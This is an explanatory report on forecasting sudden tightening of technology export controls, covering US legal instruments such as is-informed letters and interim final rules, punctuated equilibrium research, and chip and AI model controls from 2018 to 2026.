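# Forecasting abrupt tightening of technology controls after long periods of tolerance

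## Tolerance, tightening and the legal powers involved

Governments often leave a technology or financial practice alone for years and then restrict it within days. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models it was already selling, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order eighteen days later, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

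Forecasting an abrupt tightening of controls means estimating its probability. The forecaster has to find out how often similar changes have happened before and which legal powers officials could use, since the speed of a restriction depends on the power used. Both tasks need terms with fixed meanings.

### Three forms of tolerance

Tolerance is a period in which the government could restrict a practice but either leaves it legal or does not enforce the law against it. A government without the power to restrict a practice is not tolerating it, and a forecaster has no tightening to predict until the government acquires that power.

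The simplest form of tolerance is the absence of any rule. Before June 2026 no export control applied to the use of Anthropic's models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Companies had good reason to expect none. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers' remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. These advisory opinions were still on the BIS website when the order arrived, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

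In the second form, a rule exists but nobody enforces it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on some model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained AI model). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally removed most of it only a year and a half later, in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, instead treated the rule as already rescinded in May 2025.

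A stay does the same thing more formally. It suspends a rule without repealing it, usually until a set date.

Tolerance can also mean that officials enforce a licensing rule but routinely grant the licences that exporters apply for. Before 2018, US controls and licensing policy let firms across the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

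The effort needed to end tolerance depends on its form. Where no rule exists, officials need a legal theory and may have to defend it in court. A customer of Anthropic, for example, sued over the June order within eleven days. Where a rule exists but is not enforced, an announcement is enough. Where officials routinely grant licences, they can start refusing them without changing any published text. Outsiders are most likely to miss this last kind of tightening, because decisions on individual licences are mostly confidential.

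### What counts as an abrupt tightening

An abrupt tightening is a move from tolerance to restriction that is large compared with earlier changes and takes legal effect within days or weeks of its announcement. Speed is measured from the announcement because the affected companies can react only after it, even if officials have argued about the measure in private for a year. Anyone who counts cases needs a cut-off, such as thirty days, and should choose it before looking at the cases.

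The size of a change in controls is best judged against other changes in the same field. The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which is usually refused. BIS added 82 organisations to it in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, was a much larger change. It extended the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which brought in an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone, according to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

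Surprise is how unlikely informed outsiders thought the change was shortly before it happened. Speed and size should decide which cases a dataset includes, and surprise should be recorded in a separate column. Keeping only the tightenings that nobody expected would exclude every event that someone predicted well, which would make prediction look hopeless.

The June 2026 order clearly counts as an abrupt tightening. It took effect on the day it arrived and imposed a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world, where there had been no control before. It was also a surprise, because ten days earlier the president had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for cooperation between AI companies and the government. Just Security contrasted the June letter with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach.

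The BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips is harder to classify as an abrupt tightening. BIS put it on display on 16 November and it came into force on 19 November, but data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China got 90 days to obtain a licence. The law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), while Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the changes were generally anticipated and others were not. The same document also loosened controls by removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

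On balance, this case belongs in the count because the restriction on new shipments was fast and large, though its surprise should be marked as partial. A stricter definition that required a measure to bind everybody at once would exclude it. Including or excluding borderline cases like this one can change a base rate considerably when the data set has only a dozen events.

### Base rates, reference classes and forecast probabilities

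A base rate is how often an event has happened over a stated time in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If a regulator has suspended trading in 3 of the 100 companies that missed a filing deadline in the past year, those 100 companies are the reference class and the base rate is 3% a year.

Base rates are easy to calculate, but forecasters go wrong in choosing the reference class. The Entity List is an example. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. A forecaster asked in late October 2025 whether BIS would add any name in the next three months could have answered "almost certainly" based on that record. But by 26 June 2026, eight months later, BIS had added none, the longest such gap since 2008.

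The 35-day figure was correct for the years it came from, but conditions changed when the US and Chinese presidents met in Busan in October 2025 and Commerce then paused export control actions affecting China. When reporters asked why the updates had stopped, BIS gave neither this explanation nor any other direct answer, and pointed to its "many policy and enforcement tools", according to Malay Mail (2026).

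A forecast probability is a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a particular event will happen by a particular date, after adjusting the base rate for whatever is unusual about the case. An event forecast at 10% may happen without proving the forecaster wrong. Over many such forecasts, though, about one event in ten should happen, and if half of them do, the forecasts are too low.

### Powers that need no new law

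The executive branch issued the June order and the November rule without a vote in Congress, under general statutes passed years earlier that let it choose the targets. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers civilian goods and technology with military uses, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers property and financial dealings in which foreigners have an interest. China's government has comparable standing powers. The instruments differ considerably in how much warning they give.

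| Instrument | Who decides | Warning to those affected | What the public sees | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS interim final rule | BIS, sometimes at the direction of Treasury or the White House | None required | Full text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal | A further rule, or a stay |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce, without sign-off from other departments | None; it binds on receipt | Nothing, unless somebody discloses it | A second letter |
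| Entity List addition | Majority vote of a committee of four or five departments | None required | Name and licence terms in the Federal Register | Unanimous vote of the same committee |
| Treasury sanctions designation | Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control | None, so that the target cannot move its money | Name on a public list | Treasury removes the name, often after a petition |
| US delisting order | The market regulator, an exchange or the president | Weeks to years, depending on the route | Official notices | The company meets the condition, or the president withdraws the order |
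| China's export control list | Ministry of Commerce | None required | Ministry announcement | Removal on application, or suspension |
| China's unreliable entity list | An interagency "work mechanism" | Sometimes an investigation first | Ministry announcement | Removal or suspension |

**Interim final rules.** Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and then wait before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts export controls from these requirements and from the general provisions on judicial review of agency action. The president must still notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of any proposed change to the regulations and explain it, but companies have no right to advance notice or an explanation.

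An agency puts an interim final rule into effect before it collects comments. BIS used one for its October 2022 controls on advanced chips, the subject of *United States Announces Export Controls*, and again in November 2026. The 2026 rule took effect three days after it went on display, and the 60-day comment period began only when it took effect.

BIS signs these rules, but others may make the decision. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. A forecaster who follows only the speeches of BIS officials will therefore sometimes miss the people who decide.

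BIS can undo a rule as quickly as it makes one, under the same exemption. It published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November, six weeks later. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November, four days before the suspension ran out, and moved the return date to 10 January 2027.

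Tolerance under a stay therefore ends on a known date unless somebody decides to extend it, whereas ordinary tolerance continues until somebody decides to end it.

An **is-informed letter** is a private letter from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The June 2026 order was one. Commerce based it partly on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS notify a company individually when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and a short list of other countries. Licence applications then face a presumption of denial. Commerce also relied on the 2018 Act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies.

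The procedure involves few formalities. For a related set of prohibitions, on support by Americans for foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* allows oral notice, followed by a written version within two working days. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice. The secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick, signed the June letter himself.

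Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The duty to warn the two congressional committees covers amendments to the regulations, so it does not apply to a letter to one company.

The regulations also do not specify how such a letter ends. Six days after the June order, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria Commerce would use to rescind it and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from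 the licence requirement for Mythos 5 in a second letter on 26 June, and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June.

The Harvard Law Review essay called the June letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain", mainly because a user who sends a prompt and receives a reply never sees the model's weights or source code, and BIS had previously said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. For forecasting, this doubt matters more to how long a restriction lasts than to whether it is imposed, because a licence requirement binds the company at once, as Lawfare pointed out, and a court takes longer to rule.

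The Code of Federal Regulations section *"Is-informed" notices* gives BIS the same power to regulate by letter over importers of hardware for connected vehicles, so this power is not limited to exports.

**Entity List additions** are slower than letters because they go through the End-User Review Committee. Its members come from Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense and Energy, and from Treasury where appropriate. Any member can propose a name. Under the BIS procedure, the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all members agree to postpone. A department that loses the vote can appeal to a higher committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president.

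A majority of the five voting departments can add a name to the list, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a name on it. A listed organisation can ask for removal in writing. BIS says a decision takes 30 days once the committee has the request, but BIS first carries out an internal review that can add time. The committee's decision is final.

One might expect a list with this rule to grow steadily, and it did for years, but growth halted after October 2025. A forecaster can use the procedure to estimate how fast BIS can add a name once the departments want to, and how hard a listing is to reverse. Whether they want to depends on things outside the procedure, such as a truce in a trade war. The committee can also decide to send a company an is-informed letter instead of listing it publicly, so a lack of new listings does not prove that no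 new restrictions are being imposed.

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person or company, according to a 2024 BIS rule that compares the list with its own. This is harsher than the Entity List, which restricts only what others may export to the target. Treasury gives no advance notice, because money can leave the country in minutes. A designated person can petition for removal, but Treasury has no deadline to answer.

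Unlike export controls, the emergency powers behind these sanctions cannot restrict "informational materials", which might include an AI model's output. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Both points suggest that a sudden move against an AI product is more likely to come from Commerce than from Treasury, while a move against a foreign company's money will come from Treasury.

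Delisting, the removal of a company's shares from a stock exchange, is the slowest of the American instruments when done by statute. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, must ban trading in a foreign company's shares once US inspectors have been unable to examine its auditor for two consecutive years, and the count is public. The president can act faster by forbidding Americans to buy named securities, which leaves the exchanges little choice but to delist them. The November 2020 order against companies with alleged links to China's military gave investors about two months' notice.

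China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the Ministry of Commerce place foreign importers and end users on an export control list, the closest Chinese equivalent to the US Entity List. Chinese firms may not sell controlled goods to anyone on it. The law also allows temporary controls, for up to two years at a time, on goods that are not on any control list of goods.

A company on China's unreliable entity list can lose the right to import from China, export to China and make new investments there. China put 11 US entities on the list on 4 April 2025, as Xinhua reported in *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with a listed firm, and the work mechanism that runs the list decides each application.

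These measures can stop as abruptly as they start. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended an existing suspension by two months from the following day, to about 10 January 2027, when the American stay of the Affiliates Rule also expires. The two governments are using their lists to bargain, so a forecast of one side's restrictions has to take account of the other's.

### Why a count of new laws misleads

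Using major export control statutes as the reference class greatly understates how often the US abruptly tightens technology controls. Congress passed the Export Administration Act in 1979 and replaced most of it in 2018, which gives about one event in four decades. Between 2018 and 2024, BIS added to the Entity List about ten times a year. Most of those additions were too small to count as abrupt tightenings, so the true frequency lies somewhere between the two figures.

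Bills can also mislead forecasters who treat the chance of a bill passing as the chance of new restrictions. In June 2026 the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, was pending in Congress. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have that authority. Commerce nevertheless restricted remote access to Anthropic's two models by letter, and in November BIS used an interim final rule to restrict chips for data centres that sell remote computing to Chinese companies.

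It is usually better to forecast whether, by a certain date, a company will need a licence to give foreign customers access to a certain kind of model, whichever legal instrument imposes the requirement. The forecaster can then estimate the chance for each instrument and combine the estimates.

Commerce does not publish is-informed letters, although they often precede wider public restrictions, according to Just Security. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it the same evening, and Bloomberg printed the text four days later. Other recipients have less reason to disclose theirs. Any base rate drawn from the Federal Register will therefore be too low, by an amount that nobody outside the government can measure, and anyone writing a forecasting question about these letters has to specify in advance what will count as proof that one exists.

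## Why policies stay still and then jump

Most government policies hardly change from one year to the next, while a few change enormously. The best-known explanation is punctuated equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in a 1993 book on US policy towards nuclear energy, pesticides and other subjects. In this theory, a punctuation is a large policy change after a long period of little change, such as an abrupt tightening of technology controls after years of tolerance. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner 2006) presents the theory as an attempt to explain why politics is mostly stable but occasionally departs sharply from the past.

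### How ignored problems turn into large corrections

The theory starts from limited attention. Officials receive far more information than they can use, because lobbyists, think tanks and government agencies compete to supply it. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, argue that officials focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest, when ideally they would combine many into a weighted average and adjust policy a little whenever the average moved. For instance, before photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq appeared, US policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant.

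Friction adds to the neglect. It includes the effort of changing a policy and the chances others have to block the change, and it keeps a government from responding until pressure is high. Officials who have noticed a problem still have to win over other departments or find votes. The gap between policy and conditions widens in the meantime, until officials correct for several years at once. Once pressure is strong, some of the people who would have blocked a small change may also join the campaign and push for more than the problem calls for.

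Suppose pressure to restrict a practice rises by 0.8 units a year and officials do nothing until it exceeds a threshold of 3.

| Year | New pressure | Accumulated pressure | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The move in year four is four times as large as that year's new pressure, so anyone who looks only at year four will think the government overreacted. The count then restarts at zero. Over twelve years this government moves three times, by 3.2 each time, and ends up in the same place as one that moved by 0.8 every year.

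Pressure can also ease. If it falls by 0.9 in year three instead of rising, the total does not pass 3 until year six. Officials may deal with some of the pressure as it arises. If they deal with 40% of each year's new pressure, policy moves by 0.32 a year for five years and then jumps by 3.2 in the sixth.

US Social Security, the public pension system, had a similar history. Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made two very minor adjustments to it, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. The 1950 law then raised benefits by 77%, and spending grew by 25% and 37% in the next two fiscal years, according to *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003).

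### Normal pressure and fat tails

Real pressure does not rise by the same amount every year, so Jones and Baumgartner simulated a million periods and drew the new pressure in each from a normal distribution (a bell curve), where extreme values are very rare. They were testing whether friction alone could turn these inputs into a fat-tailed output, one with many more extreme values than a bell curve has.

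They measured this with kurtosis, which is the average of the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power gives rare extremes much more weight. For example, if a policy stays the same for 99 years and jumps in one, the kurtosis of its yearly changes is about 98.

The simulated inputs had a kurtosis of 2.998, and without friction the policy changes had a kurtosis of 3. With a friction threshold of 3 standard deviations, the kurtosis of policy changes rose to 370.89 because policy barely changed in most periods and changed a great deal in a few.

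That last number probably describes a case of near-total gridlock. In a simpler model, the government ignores and then forgets every signal smaller than 3. Standard normal signals exceed 3 in either direction about 27 times in 10,000, so policy does not move in the other 9,973 periods, and the kurtosis is about 381. If the government instead acts on 40% of each small signal, which is the setting the paper gives for its simulation, the kurtosis in this simpler model drops to about 12. Friction does produce fat tails, but even a modest amount of routine adjustment makes them much thinner.

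### Evidence from three countries

Nobody can observe the pressure on a government directly, so Jones and colleagues compared institutions that differ in how hard it is for them to reach a decision. They assembled 15 US data sets totaling 305,486 observations, calculated the changes from one year (or election, or trading day) to the next, and predicted that the kurtosis of those changes would be higher where decisions were harder to reach.

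Average kurtosis was broadly higher where action required more agreement. It was 6.37 for elections, share prices and newspaper coverage, where people can act without anyone else's agreement. It was 22.84 for congressional hearings, specialist reporting on Congress, executive orders and statutes, and 72.42 for federal budgets.

BIS can tighten technology controls without a vote in Congress, so the relevant comparison is between executive orders and statutes. Executive orders scored 9.75 and statutes 23.81, which suggests that a president acting alone changes policy less abruptly than Congress does. But the scores are based on the number of orders or laws on each of 19 subjects, not on how strict they were, so the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would count the same as a minor notice.

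Kurtosis is also fragile, because a handful of extreme values can decide the result. Jones and colleagues had to throw out changes of more than 1,000% before calculating it. Later studies mostly use L-kurtosis, which depends less on outliers. L-kurtosis is the average gap between the highest and lowest of four random values, minus three times the average gap between the middle two, all divided by twice the average gap between two random values. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, these average gaps are 2.059, 0.594 and 1.128, so L-kurtosis is (2.059 − 3 × 0.594) ÷ (2 × 1.128), or 0.123, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

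Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, calculated both measures for 13 series from the United States, 7 from Denmark and 12 from Belgium. None of the 32 was normally distributed. The table gives L-kurtosis for comparable series in each country.

| Country | Elections | Law-making | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 (statutes) | 0.48 to 0.54 |
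| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.26 (bills and government reports) | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Belgium | 0.14 | 0.29 (laws) | 0.64 |

Budgets stand out everywhere, but the rest of the ordering is weaker than Baumgartner and colleagues suggest. Their four US input series (elections and newspaper stories) have an average L-kurtosis of 0.26, the same as their seven series on the work of Congress and the president. US executive orders and statutes both score 0.25, so the gap in the 2003 study may be due in large part to a few outliers. The Belgian figures rest on only ten yearly changes per subject.

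Kaplaner and Steinebach (2021), in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, propose measuring policy change with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It shows how concentrated policy change is in a few periods. It is 0 if every year brings the same amount of change and close to 1 if a single year brings all of it. A normal distribution gives 0.414.

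In the worked example above, the Gini coefficient picks up a concentration of change that kurtosis misses. The repeating pattern of three still years and one jump has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, which is highly concentrated. Its kurtosis is only 2.3, below the bell curve's 3, because a jump every fourth year is too common to count as an outlier.

Kaplaner and Steinebach also tested how often L-kurtosis gives a false alarm by drawing samples from a normal distribution. When the samples had about 50 observations, L-kurtosis exceeded its true value by more than 0.05 in nearly 15% of them. A dozen export control cases are too few for a forecaster to use L-kurtosis.

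### Do authoritarian governments jump more?

Spending in China's provinces has jumped more sharply than spending in democracies. Friction alone would predict smoother policy under authoritarian governments, because a ruler who needs nobody's consent faces little of it. In *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, Chan and Zhao (2016) found a mean L-kurtosis of 0.87 in the spending of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012. National budgets in democracies range from 0.37 in Britain to 0.54 in the United States. Other regional and local budgets are a fairer comparison, and they are also lower, at 0.40 for US states and 0.36 for Danish local governments.

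Chan and Zhao attribute the difference to leaders' lack of information. Junior officials hide bad news from their superiors, and the state silences critics who would otherwise raise new problems early. Leaders then learn of a problem only once it threatens stability, and nobody can moderate their response. If that is right, regions with more visible discontent should adjust more often and jump less. Chan and Zhao used labour disputes as a sign of discontent and found a modest negative correlation with jumps (−0.276 on a scale from −1 to 1). Wealth could also explain this simple correlation, since richer provinces may have both more recorded disputes and steadier budgets.

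Comparing one country with itself avoids some of these difficulties. Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, did this for four countries that became more or less free. L-kurtosis was lower in the freer period every time:

| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
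| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Malta (British rule, then home rule) | 0.652 | 0.569 |

Malta's figure fell further, to 0.483, for 2001 to 2011. These gaps are small compared with the differences between countries, and Russia had steadier budgets in its least free period than Turkey had in its freest. In Brazil, plain kurtosis moved in the opposite direction. Turkey's freer period has only 161 observations, so chance could produce a gap of 0.05. The direction is consistent, but these results don't support a numerical estimate of how much more abruptly China will act than the United States. They also concern spending rather than technology controls. Angela Huyue Zhang's account of Chinese regulation, which a later section discusses, is closer to the subject.

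### Copying, shocks and new leaders

Jumps can come from cascades as well as from friction. In a cascade, one official acts, others take this as a sign that something is wrong and act too, and each imitation encourages the next. Because a cascade needs no backlog, it can produce a large restriction in a field where policy had kept up with events, even without a long quiet period first.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, tried to separate friction from copying in Belgium. They coded 10,555 parliamentary questions from 12 parties and 180,265 news items from nine outlets in the 1990s. They then measured how much of the change in each party's or outlet's attention they could predict from its own past (friction) and how much from what the others had just done (copying), and checked how fat-tailed the unexplained remainder was.

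Removing friction cut L-kurtosis by 41% in parliament and 24% in the media. Removing copying cut it by 16% and 8%, respectively. With both removed, it was still about 0.44, far above the value for a normal distribution, so much of the jumpiness has some other cause. The comparison probably overstates the effect of friction, because the measure of friction includes a counter that resets whenever attention surges, so it is partly built from the jumps it is used to explain. Slow reactions to the same piece of news can also look like copying.

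Walgrave and Vliegenthart expect friction where actors need each other's consent, and copying where actors compete, act independently and can watch one another. If so, an interagency committee voting on the Entity List should face friction, while governments deciding separately whether to ban the same foreign product may copy one another in a cascade.

Jones and Baumgartner accept that outside shocks such as wars and scandals can explain individual policy changes, but deny that they explain the overall pattern. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent quantities is close to normally distributed even if the separate quantities are not. When they added five very irregular variables with equal weights, the kurtosis of the sum was 2.94, close to the normal distribution's 3. When they gave one variable 80% of the weight, as officials who focus on a single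 indicator would, it rose to 5.65. French budgets also stayed nearly as punctuated when researchers left out years of war and occupation.

This reply is fair for a whole government with thousands of problems, but not for a single field. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves warn that the theorem does not cover series from one policy area, and they give the example of US defence policy, which depends heavily on whether the country is at war. AI export controls are also a single area where one event can outweigh everything else, so shocks deserve more weight there than they usually get in the theory.

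A change of leadership explains less than people tend to assume. Of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments announced in the Queen's Speech, only six (22%) came in a new government's first year, according to research that Baumgartner and colleagues cite. Such first years make up less than 22% of all years in British politics, so a new government probably does make a large shift somewhat more likely. But the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came well into an administration's term.

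### Why a tolerated industry is harder to restrict

Tolerance also gives firms and customers reason to lobby against a restriction, because firms invest in the practice and customers come to rely on the product. Jones and colleagues found that the budgets of US programmes grew in sudden jumps after the Second World War but shrank in a more orderly way, and suggested that the affected interests were slowing the cuts.

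A restriction is hard to place on this scale because it takes a permission away from an industry but also gives the government a new task. The November 2026 rule on advanced chips fits the idea that existing users have influence, since it gave a grace period to data centres that already had large Chinese customers. But BIS may just have wanted to avoid disruption.

The worked example can include defenders as a rising threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 in year one and climbs by 0.3 a year as the industry grows, while pressure still rises by 0.8. In year five, pressure is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.2, so nothing happens. In year six, pressure is 4.8 and the threshold is 4.5, so policy moves by 4.8. Compared with a threshold that stays at 3, the restriction comes two years later and is 50% larger. If the threshold climbs as fast as pressure, the restriction never comes. Whether the risk of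 a crackdown rises with time depends on which of these cases is more typical, which a later section discusses.

### What fat tails cannot prove

The most damaging criticism is that a fat-tailed distribution of policy changes does not prove friction. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, shows that the usual test assumes the spread of pressure on a government stays constant over time. If pressure varies more in some years than in others, a government that responds in exact proportion to it will also produce fat tails.

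A little turbulence in political pressure can give policy changes a high kurtosis without any friction. Suppose pressure is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in the tenth, and policy follows it perfectly. The kurtosis of policy changes is then 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 625) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25)², or about 16, which is higher than the 2003 score for executive orders. Desmarais found shifting spread of this kind in a major US opinion survey question.

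Baumgartner and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They argued that institutions in the same country face the same problems, so differences in inputs cannot explain why budgets are more punctuated than elections. This argument works for budgets, where the difference is large in all three countries. It is much weaker for laws and executive orders, whose L-kurtosis is hardly higher than that of elections in the United States. Jones and colleagues also conceded that their method cannot cleanly separate friction from cascades.

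The theory is even less useful for predicting timing. Jones and colleagues compare policy changes to earthquakes, whose sizes follow a regular pattern although nobody can predict a particular one. The threshold for a policy response also moves for political reasons. It rises when the agenda is crowded and falls when a related issue gets attention, so no given level of a problem reliably triggers a response. *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* (Lewallen 2024) argues that congressional reforms in the 1990s made it easier for majority leaders to enact their agenda and disrupted the routines behind gradual change. Estimates from earlier decades may therefore not apply now.

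### What a forecaster can use

Policy changes reliably have fat tails, whatever mix of causes produces them, so a forecaster who assumes a normal curve will badly underestimate the chance of large ones. Under a normal curve, an increase of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two. For US budget authority from 1947 to 2000, the slope that Jones and colleagues estimated implies that doubling the size of an increase made it only about half as common. Laws, hearings and executive orders had thinner tails than budgets, so the drop-off for most controls is likely to be steeper than this but still far gentler than under a normal curve.

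A forecaster extrapolating from the ordinary batches of Entity List additions in 2025 might have expected the next action to cover a few dozen organisations, but the Affiliates Rule reached thousands. A better forecast would have put most of the probability on another ordinary batch or no action, and a few per cent on a change a hundred times larger.

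## US export controls on chips and AI models, 2018 to 2026

The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips and AI models in seven large steps between May 2019 and November 2026. The 2018 order against the Chinese phone maker ZTE, the AI Diffusion Rule, the 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip and the Affiliates Rule also tightened controls, but they are more useful as evidence of how long such measures last.

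To compare the seven, a forecaster has to code every case on the same points:

1. Years of tolerance. The clock starts once the practice exists in its present form and officials have publicly shown that they know of it. It stops when the government announces the restriction.
2. Whether a rule already existed, meaning a published US restriction on the same customer or on a close substitute for the product.
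3. The trigger, which is the event that officials or reporters linked to the measure at the time. Some measures have none.
4. The instrument, such as an interim final rule or an is-informed letter.
5. Days of notice between the announcement and the date when the restriction binds new transactions. Grace periods for existing business go in a separate note.
6. What happened next, including extensions, retaliation and reversals.

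Choosing when the period of tolerance began takes the most judgement. American firms sold parts to Huawei long before anyone in Washington called the company a security risk, so counting from the first sale would include years in which officials had no reason to act.

### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, because of the risk of espionage. Selling to Huawei remained legal, and by 2018 the company was buying about $11 billion of American goods and services a year. On 15 May 2019 the Commerce Department announced that it would add Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries to the Entity List. The listing took effect the next day, ending a period of tolerance that lasted 6.6 years if counted from the committee's warning.

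BIS based its May 2019 listing of Huawei on a criminal indictment, made public that January, that accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran. The listing was announced nearly four months later, five days after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods because trade talks were failing. The trade dispute probably determined the timing. A coder should record both the indictment and the trade dispute, because the court case alone gave forecasters no reason to expect the listing in May.

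The restriction was much weaker in practice than on paper. Four days after it took effect, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American firms keep supporting existing networks and phones for 90 days, and it kept renewing that licence until August 2020. Huawei could also still have TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, make the chips it designed, using American equipment. The listing covered goods from the United States and foreign goods with a substantial share of American content, and chips made in Taiwan usually did not fall into either group.

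BIS closed this gap on 15 May 2020, exactly a year after announcing the listing. Foreign factories now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips it had designed if they used American equipment or software to make them. The requirement covered new orders at once and gave factories 120 days to deliver chips already in production. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so BIS extended the requirement to those in August 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business.

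The extension is best coded as a separate case. It ended a different practice, the supply of foreign-made chips to a company already on the list, and that practice had lasted only a year.

### The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying them. Ordinary Chinese companies could keep buying the most powerful American processors for another 7.6 years, until BIS issued an interim final rule on 7 October 2022 that set up controls on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them.

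The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rule took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October, so notice ranged from none to 14 days.

No single event prompted the 2022 rule, which officials presented as a deliberate change of strategy. Nvidia and AMD had received letters about their best chips that August. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

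Nvidia found a way around the rule in about a month. Its A100 chip had a processing-power score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second, so it could not be sold freely in China. The company cut the transfer rate to 400, kept the processing power the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

BIS responded on 17 October 2023 with another interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the test for transfer speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A800 could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), so it now needed a licence. BIS also added a test that divided TPP by the chip's area, to stop manufacturers from avoiding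 the controls by selling many small, dense chips in place of one large one.

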